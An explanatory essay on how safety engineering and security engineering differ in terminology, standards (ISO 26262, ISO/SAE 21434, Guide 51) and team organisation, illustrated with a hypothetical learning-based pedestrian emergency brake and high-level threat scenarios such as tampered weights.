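# How safety engineering and security engineering differ in language and organisation, and what this means for systems that learn

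## What do safety engineers and security engineers each do?

Safety engineering aims to prevent a system from causing unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. Security engineering aims to protect a system, and what it holds, from deliberate attack. A modern car needs both, since a broken sensor or an attacker could make it brake at the wrong moment. The two disciplines developed separately, and their practitioners usually work in separate teams under separate standards. Both use terms such as risk, harm, integrity and assurance, but they often mean different things by them. The boundary between the two fields is also disputed.

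Many systems now contain parts whose behaviour comes from training data. Most of the people who build those parts come from neither safety engineering nor security engineering, and they have their own habits and vocabulary.

### Safety engineering

Engineers developed most of the formal approaches to safety after the Second World War, working separately in nuclear power, civil aviation, chemicals and defence. System safety, which treats safety as a matter for the whole system, came out of the American missile programme after a series of accidents described in *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013). Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during testing. The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error, but the missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large percentage of the early losses to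 deficiencies in design, operations and management. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon system with a contractual safety programme, and NASA set up a similar programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

A safety engineer mainly asks how a system could hurt someone and how to prevent that. Broken parts cause only some accidents. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost although every component worked as specified. The loss came from the interaction between the sensors on the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines.

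Safety engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks, as when a solder joint cracks. Engineers can't predict when a given unit will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate from enough units, and a spare running in parallel gives protection. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and every copy of the product contains the mistake, so a second copy of the same software fails along with the original. Software does not wear out, and Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, note that safety engineers' failure models assume it will always fail in the same way.

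It is hard to estimate a rate for mistakes that nobody has found yet, so safety standards largely rely on grades of rigour called integrity levels. The more that depends on a safety function, the more rigorously it must be developed and tested. In general industry the grades are SIL 1 to SIL 4 (safety integrity levels). In cars they are ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the strictest, and anything below A needs only ordinary quality management. Menon and Vidalis point out that security regulations do not commonly prescribe anything similar.

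Safety engineers tend to have trained in mechanical, electrical or systems engineering and to know one industry well. They keep a list of hazards, meaning potential sources of harm, and track what the project has done about each. They derive safety goals from the hazards. These goals are top-level statements of what the system must always or never do. They also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Menon and Vidalis say engineers should develop the safety case in parallel with the system and update it whenever the system changes.

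### Security engineering

Computer security is a little younger and began with shared computers. In the early 1960s universities started to build time-sharing systems, which several people could use at once from separate terminals. By 1963 one at MIT served up to 24 users. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that designers had to stop one user's program from overwriting another's memory, but few people at the universities minded much if one user could read another's data. The armed services were far more concerned about this. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computer conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile", and that stopping illegal reading mattered as much as stopping illegal writing.

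That October the Pentagon's research agency organised a task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), dealt with safeguards for classified information on shared computers. A second panel, under the consultant James Anderson, found in 1972 that whenever "tiger teams" had tried to get round the controls of an existing system, they had succeeded.

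Peters's remark still fairly summarises the outlook. A safety engineer asks what might go wrong, while a security engineer asks who would want to make it go wrong, what they would be after and how they would get in. Security engineers call the target an asset, which can be anything of value, such as data, a function or a signal on a wire.

Security engineers usually describe the protection of an asset in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody reads it without authorisation, integrity that nobody alters it without authorisation, and availability that it is there when needed. Their weight varies with the customer. MacKenzie and Pottinger observe that for the military "security" chiefly meant confidentiality, while banks cared more about integrity, since a bank can survive a leaked balance more easily than a forged one. For a car's brakes, integrity and availability plainly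 come first. (An integrity level, despite the name, has nothing to do with integrity in this sense. It grades engineering effort.)

Security engineers more often come from computer science, networking or cryptography, and some have the job of breaking into systems at the owner's request. Their counterpart to the hazard list is the threat model, which describes who might attack the system, through which weaknesses and why. A common aid is STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Security engineers use the threat model to choose controls such as encryption, access restrictions and digital signatures.

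After release, security engineers handle vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. They watch the system, take in reports of new weaknesses, issue patches and respond to break-ins. They spend far more of their time on this than safety engineers spend on the equivalent work because, as Menon and Vidalis remark, an accident is usually obvious at once, whereas a breach can go unnoticed for a long time. Each patch also changes a system that the safety engineers had finished checking, so they have to check the effect of the change.

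### The steps of a HARA and a TARA

The car industry has written both kinds of analysis into standards, which makes them easier to compare. ISO 26262, on functional safety, contains the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity, contains the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Both analyses begin with the "item", the system or group of systems that performs a function for the whole vehicle.

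In a HARA, following the order in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the engineers:

1. define the item and its boundaries;
2. list the ways it could malfunction and the hazards that could follow;
3. combine each hazard with driving situations to get "hazardous events", since brakes that fail in an empty car park are a different matter from brakes that fail at a crossing;
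4. assess the risk of each hazardous event and assign it an ASIL, or quality management only;
5. write at least one safety goal for each event that has an ASIL.

Engineers derive all later safety requirements from those goals. *SafetyLens* (2020) describes how they first derive functional safety requirements from a goal, then technical requirements, which they allocate to particular hardware and software components.

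A TARA has more steps. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives seven activities, which come after the definition of the item:

1. identify the assets, and the damage to road users that could follow if one lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability;
2. identify threat scenarios, meaning ways in which that loss could come about;
3. rate the impact of the damage, which may be to safety, finances, operation or privacy;
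4. trace the attack paths, the sequences of deliberate actions that would carry out each threat;
5. rate how feasible each path is for an attacker;
6. determine a risk value from impact and feasibility;
7. decide whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from the standard's own annex, a headlamp system. One asset is the signal for the lamps to be on. If it loses its integrity, the lamps may go out while the car is travelling at night, and the car may hit a tree. The threat scenario is that somebody spoofs the signal. The attack path runs from the navigation unit's Bluetooth connection through a chain of the car's control computers to the lamps. Bluetooth, the cellular link and the diagnostic socket are all possible ways in,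 but they lie outside the boundary of the headlamp item, so an engineer who looked only at the lamps and their switch would miss them.

Attackers also learn, so a TARA goes out of date even if the car stays the same. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) argues that engineers must keep updating the TARA throughout the vehicle's life.

### What a learned component is

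Both analyses assume that someone can say what each part is supposed to do. This is true of most software, because programmers work from a specification and reviewers can ask which requirement a line of code serves.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training data rather than programming. The usual kind today is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train one to find pedestrians, engineers give it many images with the pedestrians already marked, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs roughly match the marks. The engineers don't write a description of what a pedestrian looks like, and probably couldn't.

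Engineers still write specifications for such a part, but of a different kind. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an open-source pedestrian emergency brake called SMIRK and published its requirements in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. One requirement limits the network's miss rate for pedestrians within 50 metres to 7%. An engineer can test whether the network meets this requirement without knowing which pedestrians are in the 7%. They might be a random scatter, or they might be everyone in a dark coat. The network's weights determine which pedestrians it misses, but an engineer cannot find this out by reading them.

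*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists this opacity among five limitations of the networks that interpret a self-driving car's surroundings. Another is poor generalisation, which means that networks often do badly on scenes that differ from their training data, such as rare or novel situations. Better data fixes some of these limitations, but according to the paper, others are inherent in how the networks work and are harder to remove. A network's errors also don't fit neatly into the older scheme of failures. They are systematic, in that the same image will normally produce the same wrong answer in every car, but there may be no faulty line of code to find and correct.

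### The running example: an emergency brake that learns

An automatic emergency brake stops or slows the car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a pledge to fit these brakes to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. Detecting pedestrians is the harder part. A federal standard will require all new light vehicles to do this, but Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the US road-safety regulator has proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The regulator's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

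SMIRK is a good example because its makers published nearly everything about it. It has a radar, a forward-facing camera and several pieces of software. When the radar picks up an object, a small program calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If it detects one, the image goes through what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage. A second network checks whether the image is too unlike the training data to be trusted, and hand-written rules check for physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the overall confidence is above a threshold, the brake manager signals the brakes.

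The project team generated the training data in a driving simulator. Eight human figures each moved through 616 scenarios at set speeds, angles and distances, and simple shapes such as cones and spheres crossed the road in another hundred. The developers used three of the figures, all adults, to build the detector and kept the other five, including the only child, for testing. SMIRK operates in very easy conditions, on a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, yet the safety case for its learned component contains 34 separate artefacts.

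The team found two hazards in their HARA. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard when none is in its way, which they call ghost braking. They did not carry out a TARA. Security had a low priority in the project because they were following ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, which excludes deliberate attacks. SMIRK also runs only in a simulator.

The running example is therefore a hypothetical production car that uses SMIRK's design and has the usual cellular, Bluetooth and diagnostic-socket connections, as well as an update channel. The manufacturer collects new images from the road, labels them, retrains the detector and sends the new weights to every car over the cellular link. Pavlitska and colleagues count the model-update and training pipeline among the assets of such a system. Anyone who can tamper with the images or the weights can change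 how the brake behaves without touching a car.

Of the three teams that work on this brake, the safety team runs the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), sets the safety goals and writes the safety case. The security team runs the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), protects the connections and the update channel, and deals with vulnerabilities once the cars are on the road. Ponsard, Massonet and Dallons describe much the same division in their work on a connected car with automated braking. The safety engineer identified failure modes and how they spread, while security engineers analysed possible attacks.

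The machine-learning team gathers and labels the images, trains the detector and chooses which trained version to ship. It chooses with a fitness function, a formula that reduces each candidate's test results to a single score. Borg and colleagues found that this formula encodes essential trade-offs and concluded that the whole project team has to agree on it. For instance, a formula that penalises ghost braking heavily may give a higher score to a detector that misses more people.

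## Where is the line between safety and security drawn?

An attacker who alters the weights of a pedestrian detector can make a car run someone over. Some engineers would call this a safety problem because a car has hurt a pedestrian. Others would call it a security problem because somebody attacked the car. They are using different criteria. If the criterion is intent, safety deals with accidents and security with malice. If it is direction, safety deals with harm a system does to its surroundings, and security with harm the surroundings do to the system. The two criteria often give the same answer, which may be why people seldom say which one they mean.

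### Intent

Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, credits the intent criterion to *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (Burns, McDermid and Dobson, 1992). By this criterion, an event belongs to security if somebody intended its adverse consequences, and to safety if nobody did. Burns, McDermid and Dobson also distinguish the two by how the harm comes about. The failure of a safety-critical system can harm people directly, whereas the failure of a security-critical system makes it easier for somebody else to harm them. In the running example, the brake would be safety-critical and the update channel security-critical.

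*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies the intent criterion to AI, separating unintentional from intentional harm.

An accident and an attack can hurt a pedestrian equally, so it isn't obvious why motive should matter to an engineer. In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2015) pointed out that a system's properties determine the consequences in the same way whether the cause is chance or a deliberate act. Bishop (2015) agreed, but replied that the causes differ. A conventional safety analysis deals with a fairly fixed set of causes, such as equipment faults and power failures, while people keep inventing new attacks on the same system.

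*Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) offers a reason for this. Safety engineers design for weather and human error that they expect to stay within certain limits, but an intelligent adversary can deliberately go outside those limits. For example, rain may blur a camera image by chance, while an attacker can search for a pattern of pixels that makes the detector overlook a person.

### Direction

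In *Safety vs. Security?* (2006), Line and colleagues distinguish safety from security by the direction of the effect. Roughly, a system is safe if it cannot affect its environment in an undesirable way, and secure if its environment cannot affect it in an undesirable way. In *Safety Versus Security*, a paper about the nuclear industry, Clements and StJohn-Green quote a shorter version that they trace to the software engineer Barry Boehm: safety means "the system must not harm the world", and security means "the world must not harm the system". In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) finds the same idea in work by Bloomfield and Rushby, but cautions that it is not a complete definition.

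*Assurance of System Safety* (2019) describes both safety and security as protecting an asset from an undesired event caused by an agent. In safety, the assets are people, animals or the environment, and the agent is the system. In security, the asset is something inside the system, such as information, and the agent is an attacker.

Drawing the line by direction doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. However, it requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and engineers can draw that boundary in several places. If the system is only the car, the people who label the training images are part of its surroundings, but if it includes the training pipeline, a labeller who sabotages the images is attacking from within. Karanikas's example of an attack from within is the 1984 assassination of Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards.

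Accidents can also cross the boundary in both directions. Karanikas gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which began in the environment and then badly damaged it. The nuclear industry in general is hard to classify by the direction criterion. Nuclear safety and nuclear security share the purpose of protecting people, society and the environment from releases of radiation (Berg, 2014). Both therefore guard against harm in the same direction, and they differ only in whether the harm is intended.

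### Crossing the two criteria

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet combined the criteria in *The SEMA referential framework* (2010), where SEMA stands for System–Environment and Malicious–Accidental. They had outlined the idea in *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (2009).

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet found dozens of definitions of safety and security, some of them "completely incompatible" with one another. Kriaa (2016) notes, for example, that electrical engineers and nuclear engineers mean different things by the two words. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet developed SEMA, a framework in which each community can mark what it means, instead of adding another pair of definitions. They mapped the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between them.

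The map classifies harm by intent, which is malicious or accidental, and by direction, which is from the system to its environment, from the environment to the system, or within the system itself. Combining the two gives six sub-notions. On the accidental side, an emergency brake must not injure people through its own faults, must withstand glare and dirt, and must not let a fault in one part bring down the others. On the malicious side, it must not become a weapon, must keep intruders out, and must limit what an intruder can do from a compromised part. When a community says "safety" or "security", it may mean any one or more of these six.

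The map has four boxes if we leave out harm to the system itself. The table places one event from the emergency-brake example in each box, according to where the harm ends up.

| | The system harms its surroundings | The surroundings harm the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | The detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat and the car hits them. *Safety by both criteria.* | Road salt corrodes the radar. *Safety by intent, security by direction.* |
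| **Malice** | An attacker sends out altered weights and cars stop braking for pedestrians. *Security by intent, safety by direction.* | A rival company copies the weights from the manufacturer's server. *Security by both criteria.* |

The missed pedestrian and the copied weights are easy to classify because each matters to only one field. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) gives similar examples: the theft of personal information has no direct safety element, and a purely physical failure unrelated to software has no security element.

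The corroded radar is a strong reason not to draw the line by direction alone. Taken literally, that criterion would make corrosion a security matter, and I doubt any security team would agree to handle it.

The most important case is the altered weights, where an attacker damages the system and the damaged system then hits a pedestrian. If the line is drawn by direction, the first step is a security matter and the second a safety matter. If it is drawn by intent, the whole event belongs to security. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, find the overlap between the disciplines in cases like this, where people are harmed as part of an attack or as a side effect of it. McDermid also co-wrote the 1992 paper, and a quarter of a century later he and his co-authors still described the boundaries as "at times, difficult to define clearly". Such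 an attack is not far-fetched, and Bloomfield (2013) warns that a system able to injure people could give attackers a means of causing widespread damage or panic.

Many working definitions combine both criteria implicitly. For fortiss, a German research institute, safety concerns catastrophic events caused by a malfunctioning system, and security concerns attacks on the system by malicious agents. Each half describes a case where the criteria agree. An attack that makes the system hurt a bystander fits neither half neatly, so a team that reads its own half literally could reasonably conclude that the other team is handling it. Clements and StJohn-Green have a similar worry about Boehm's slogan, whose symmetry suggests that the two disciplines together cover every risk and never conflict. They say this is true only if people actively coordinate the work.

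An event that clearly belongs to one discipline can still be caused by the other's work. Kriaa retells a story about a European luxury car that was stolen unusually often. Its designers had made the doors unlock after a rollover so that people could get out, and the car detected a rollover by the weight on its roof. Thieves found they could open a locked car by jumping on the roof. The theft is a security event by either criterion, but a safety feature made it possible.

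### Jore's objection to intent

Jore (2017) objects in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety* that intent cannot be enough to separate the fields, because it plays a part in safety research too. This is clearly right about actions, since people often cause accidents by doing things on purpose. If a driver deliberately switches off the emergency brake because its warnings are annoying, and the car then hits somebody, few people would call it a breach of security.

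Jore proposes replacing "intentional" with "malicious", so that security means the ability to prepare for, withstand and recover from dangers that people cause by deliberate and malicious acts, such as terrorism, sabotage or hacking. Karanikas accepts much the same objection but keeps intent, applying it to the outcome instead of the action. If a driver means to switch off the brake but does not mean to hit anyone, the event is still a matter of safety.

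Investigators do not always follow this rule. Karanikas finds it strange that they treated the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event, even though the co-pilot caused it deliberately.

Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, consider people's objectives as well as their intent. They treat security as the part of safety that concerns intentional harm, and argue that a safety issue becomes a security issue when different parties' objectives conflict. They picture objectives as arrows. If the angle between two arrows is more than 90 degrees, one party's progress sets the other back. Nobody can measure such an angle, so this is more an illustration than a method, but it helps with some cases that "malicious" leaves unclear. Activists who disable a fleet of cars to protest against road deaths may mean well, but their objectives conflict with the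 owners' and they intend the outcome, so on this account it is a security issue.

I think these three replies meet the objection. Jore has shown that the crude version of the intent criterion fails, but each reply repairs it. All three still require somebody to find out what the intruder wanted, which is hard when the intruder is a person and harder when it is an AI agent. The engineering company ABB avoids this problem. Karanikas reports that ABB counts illegal or unwanted penetration, interference with proper operation and inappropriate access to confidential information as security problems "regardless of motivation". But this widens the definition of security to include a good deal of innocent meddling.

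### Languages with one word for both

Many languages use the same word for safety and security. Clements and StJohn-Green list Spanish (*seguridad*), Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Danish, and Kriaa adds German (*Sicherheit*). In Chinese the word is *anquan*. The Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262 has "functional *anquan*" in its title, and several Chinese standards on vehicle cybersecurity have "information *anquan*" in theirs. Zhao complains that "safety-security co-assurance", the coordinated assurance of both properties, becomes something like "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance" in Chinese. The proposed solution is to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word from public protection and diplomacy, for security.

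It seems plausible that this causes trouble at work, but there is little evidence. Clements and StJohn-Green describe a briefing on nuclear security for senior leaders of nuclear facilities, whose backgrounds were in engineering and safety. The presenters wrote it in English and had it translated into Spanish, and at the dry run somebody noticed that the translation had lost the distinction between safety and security. This one anecdote is about a mistake that people caught in time, and the paper's other examples are hypothetical, such as a manager who turns down a request for security money because "Seguridad is already funded".

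Zhao's main example is also hypothetical, though it closely resembles the running example. A safety case for an automated vehicle claims that the engineers have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker could defeat that claim by bypassing the signature check on updates and installing one that changes a perception threshold. Zhao argues that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough and never request a threat model. Zhao grants that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, but argues that they have to reconstruct it from context each time, and that forms and checklists can't do that.

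Neither paper compares projects in languages that have one word for both safety and security with projects in English. Such a comparison would be useful because German and English-speaking engineers can work to the same two car standards. Having two words does not by itself prevent confusion. English has two, and Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet still found dozens of definitions. French also has two, *sûreté* and *sécurité*. In Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, *sûreté* means protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in the phrase for nuclear safety.

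### Misuse, curiosity, pranks and carelessness

English can also blur the line between safety and security. The English version of Zhao's paper lists "foreseeable misuse" as a source of safety risk and "misuse" as a source of security risk. The Chinese version uses two different words, *wuyong* for using something wrongly and *lanyong* for abusing it.

Foreseeable misuse is the easiest grey case to classify. For example, a driver who has learned that the car brakes for pedestrians starts reading messages at the wheel. The driver does this on purpose but doesn't want to hurt anyone, so the case belongs to safety under both Jore's and Karanikas's criteria. ISO 21448, the standard that SMIRK's developers followed, covers foreseeable misuse.

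Curious users are harder to classify. Suppose an owner who is tired of ghost braking plugs a laptop into the diagnostic socket and raises the confidence threshold for braking. The car now brakes less often when nothing is there, but it is also less likely to brake for people. The owner has no malice and intends no harm, so Jore and Karanikas would have to call this safety. ABB would call it security, which fits the practical work better because the obvious protection is a lock on the diagnostic socket. The security team would build that lock anyway, and it works equally well against a saboteur.

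The criteria can also give different answers about a prank. Suppose some teenagers push a life-size cardboard figure towards the road to watch the cars brake, and a van runs into the back of a braking car. The teenagers intended the braking but not the collision, so the answer under Karanikas's criterion depends on which outcome one counts. Under Jore's, it depends on whether mischief counts as malice. For Blokland and Reniers, it is probably a security matter, since the drivers' aims and the teenagers' aims conflict. ABB's definition is hard to apply because nobody broke into anything and the automatic brake did roughly what its designers wanted when it detected something shaped like a person.

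Negligent insiders pose a different problem for the intent criterion. Zhao lists insiders among the sources of security risk, but a careless insider does not intend harm. For example, an engineer who is authorised to update the detector might send every car the wrong file by mistake. Under the intent criterion this is an accident, and so a matter for safety. But at first the manufacturer can see only that cars have begun to miss pedestrians after an update, and a successful attack would look the same. The safety and security teams both have to respond before anyone knows whether the cause was deliberate.

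## What do hazard, threat and harm mean in each discipline?

The safety team for the emergency brake keeps a list of hazards, and the security team keeps a list of threats. The two terms differ in more than whether they refer to accidents or attacks. A safety engineer usually records a hazard as something dangerous that the system does, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. A threat is a possible cause of trouble, so it comes earlier in the sequence of events, and the trouble may be a leaked file that injures nobody.

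### The definitions in the standards

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, publish Guide 51 for people who draft safety standards, and many of those standards use its wording. The guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm can be to people, property or the environment. The 1999 edition had "physical injury" where the 2014 edition has "injury", which perhaps leaves more room for psychological harm. The older wording remains in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, while Electropedia's *hazard* (2013) uses the same four words as Guide 51. The IEC also publishes IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, which the car industry adapted into ISO 26262.

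The car industry narrowed the meanings of "harm" and "hazard" when adapting it. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary, reproduces the definitions, in which harm means harm to persons only and a hazard must come from "malfunctioning behaviour" of the item. A note under the definition of hazard adds that the general meaning is wider. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the vocabulary, also excludes electric shock, fire, smoke, toxicity and similar dangers unless a malfunction directly causes them.

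The restriction to malfunctions is hard to apply to a learned component. Suppose SMIRK's network misses a pedestrian but stays within the 7% miss rate that its specification allows. It is debatable whether anything has malfunctioned, and if nothing has, there is no hazard in the sense of ISO 26262. ISO 21448, which SMIRK's developers followed, exists for such cases. ISO 26262 is being revised, so its wording may change. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists the new vocabulary as a working draft whose comment period closed in March 2026.

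The first edition of the car security standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021), defines "asset", "threat scenario" and "damage scenario". An asset has properties worth protecting, a threat scenario is a way of compromising them, and a damage scenario is the bad result for a road user. The standard has no separate entry for "hazard", "harm" or "threat".

General information security has its own family of standards, numbered from ISO/IEC 27000 upwards. ISO/IEC 27005 defines "threat"; its current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). ISO/IEC 27000 was the family's glossary until a new edition came out in July 2026, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), whose foreword describes it as "no longer a terminology document". IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27000* (2026), a commentary on the standard, counts twelve remaining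 terms where there had been dozens, and attributes the cut to a policy decision at ISO. ISO/IEC 27005 still refers readers to ISO/IEC 27000 for further vocabulary. The reference names no edition, so the newest one applies, and readers who follow it will now find few terms there. The old definitions remain available in online databases.

| Word | Where | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | "injury or damage to the health of people"; also damage to property or to the environment |
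| Harm | IEC vocabulary, Electropedia | As in Guide 51, but with "physical injury" |
| Harm | ISO 26262, from *ISO 26262 용어* | "physical injury or damage to the health of persons" |
| Hazard | ISO/IEC Guide 51 and Electropedia | "potential source of harm" |
| Hazard | ISO 26262, from *ISO 26262 용어* | "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item" |
| Asset | ISO/SAE 21434 | "object that has value, or contributes to value" |
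| Threat scenario | ISO/SAE 21434 | "potential cause of compromise of cybersecurity properties" of assets, leading to a damage scenario |
| Damage scenario | ISO/SAE 21434 | "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user" |
| Threat | ISO/IEC 27005 | "potential cause of an information security incident" that could damage a system or harm an organisation |

The definition of a threat in ISO/IEC 27005 does not require an attacker, although people tend to assume there is one. The draft of the new ISO/IEC 27000, which the Slovenian standards institute (SIST) circulated as *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), lists human error, fire, flood and climate change as sources of threats, alongside fraud and sabotage.

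The car standard, ISO/SAE 21434, is stricter. An attack path there consists of "deliberate actions". To match this, the drafters changed the definition of a vulnerability they had borrowed from the old ISO/IEC 27000 glossary, from a weakness that threats could exploit to one that somebody can exploit "as part of an attack path".

Two security engineers at the same manufacturer could disagree about what a threat is. Suppose a flood damages the server that holds the brake's training images, and the next version of the detector is worse as a result. The engineer who looks after the servers under ISO/IEC 27005 would call the flood a threat. The engineer who writes the car's TARA would not, because nobody attacked the server.

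### Leveson's narrower use of "hazard"

In everyday English, a hazard is often something outside the system, such as an icy road or a mountain hidden in cloud. This use fits Guide 51, because a mountain is a potential source of harm to an aircraft. It does not fit Leveson's definition, in which a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the surroundings are bad enough. Under that definition, the mountain is part of the surroundings, and the hazard is that the aircraft is too close to it.

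The reason is that aircraft designers cannot remove a mountain, but they can design the aircraft, and write the procedures for its crew, so that it keeps its distance. A hazard list in this sense contains only things that the designers can do something about. For the emergency brake, the hazard would be that the car keeps going towards a person without braking, and low sun and dark coats would not be on the list. The two hazards that SMIRK's developers found, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing, fit Leveson's usage because each describes what the car does.

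Not every safety engineer accepts the restriction. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary with commentary, defines a hazard as a phenomenon of the system, its environment or both that substantially raises risk, and distinguishes a "system hazard" from an "environmental hazard". The commentary also raises an objection to definitions like Leveson's. If a hazard is any state of the system that some plausible state of the environment could turn into an accident, then an ordinary airline flight is a hazard, because the aircraft might meet a storm, and so is any car moving along a road that people cross.

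Leveson solves this problem by counting as hazards only the states that designers and operators never want to occur. Airlines want their aircraft to fly, but never inside a severe storm. The definition then depends on what somebody wants, which is a minor drawback for most systems. It is slightly more serious for the brake, because the developers have already accepted that the detector will miss some pedestrians, and they have to decide whether a miss they have accepted is a state they never want.

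In Leveson's usage, an attacker is never a hazard, because attackers, like the mountain, are outside the system and the designers can't remove them. Leveson treats "vulnerability" as the security equivalent of "hazard". This follows from the definition of a hazard if the attacker counts as part of the surroundings. A car with a badly protected update channel may brake perfectly for years, but the weak channel is still a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are at their worst.

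### Firesmith's common model

Firesmith (2003), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, matched "hazard" with "threat" instead. *Common Concepts Underlying Safety, Security, and Survivability Engineering* argued that safety and security engineering used different terms and processes, which emphasised their differences and obscured their similarities. (Survivability engineering, a smaller field, tries to keep essential services going through accidents and attacks.) Firesmith diagrammed the main concepts in each field and the relations between them, and the diagrams had almost the same shape.

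Firesmith's safety and security diagrams share many words, including asset, harm, risk and vulnerability. Where the words differ, he paired them, so an accident corresponds to an attack, a hazard to a threat, and a safeguard to a countermeasure. A hazard is a situation that makes accidents more likely, such as an underground train moving with its doors open, and a threat is a situation that makes attacks more likely.

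Firesmith then proposed a common word for each of the main pairs. "Incident" would cover accidents and attacks, and "danger" would cover hazards and threats. Safety, security and survivability would become kinds of "defensibility". Some people were already using "integrity" for the combination, but Firesmith rejected the word because it had a specific meaning in security.

Accident and attack don't quite correspond, because an accident, as Firesmith defines it, has caused harm, while an attack is an attempt that may fail. Firesmith proposes matching accidents with successful attacks and near misses with unsuccessful ones. This distinction is easy to forget in everyday use, but it affects any comparison of numbers. If a security team reports a thousand attacks and a safety team reports two accidents, the first count may include failed attempts, while the second excludes near misses.

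A more fundamental difference between hazard and threat is that Firesmith's threat includes a potential attacker and conditions that give the attacker a motive, while a hazard contains nothing like this. An engineer can remove the hazard on the train with an interlock that keeps the doors shut while the train is moving. An interlock can't remove an attacker, so the engineer can only make the attack harder or the prize less attractive. The two terms match better if hazards can also lie outside the system, as Firesmith allows with examples such as fires and earthquakes, but they don't match at all in Leveson's usage.

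The two diagrams are also parallel, with hazards leading to accidents and threats leading to attacks. The case of the altered weights fits neither sequence, because an attack produces a hazard. Firesmith notes that attacks may cause safety hazards, which then cause accidents, and that accidents may leave weaknesses for attackers to exploit. But if the attacker wanted the collision, the safety term "accident" does not fit, since Firesmith defines an accident as unplanned and unintended.

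### Three translations of one event

Without a shared model, a safety engineer who reads a TARA has to translate its terms into those of safety engineering. The engineer may be tempted to treat a threat as a kind of hazard, a threat as a cause of a hazard, or a hazard as a damage scenario. Each translation is easier to judge on a concrete case.

Suppose the cars do not properly check who sent an update. An attacker uses this weakness to install altered weights that stop the detector from recognising people. Some days later, a woman crosses the road in front of one of the cars, which does not brake and hits her. In the security analysis, the asset is the weights, which have lost their integrity. The table shows roughly where each part of the example fits in the safety and security analyses.

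| What happens | In the HARA | In the TARA |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not properly check who sent an update | Nothing | Vulnerability |
| An attacker installs altered weights | Nothing | Threat scenario, with an attack path |
| The car does not brake for the woman | Hazard | Damage scenario |
| The car hits her | Harm | Damage scenario |

Whether a threat is a kind of hazard depends on the definition of hazard. Under Guide 51 it seems to be one, because somebody who can alter the weights is a potential source of harm. Under ISO 26262 it is not, because an attacker is not malfunctioning behaviour of the item. It is not a hazard in Leveson's usage either, because the attacker is outside the system.

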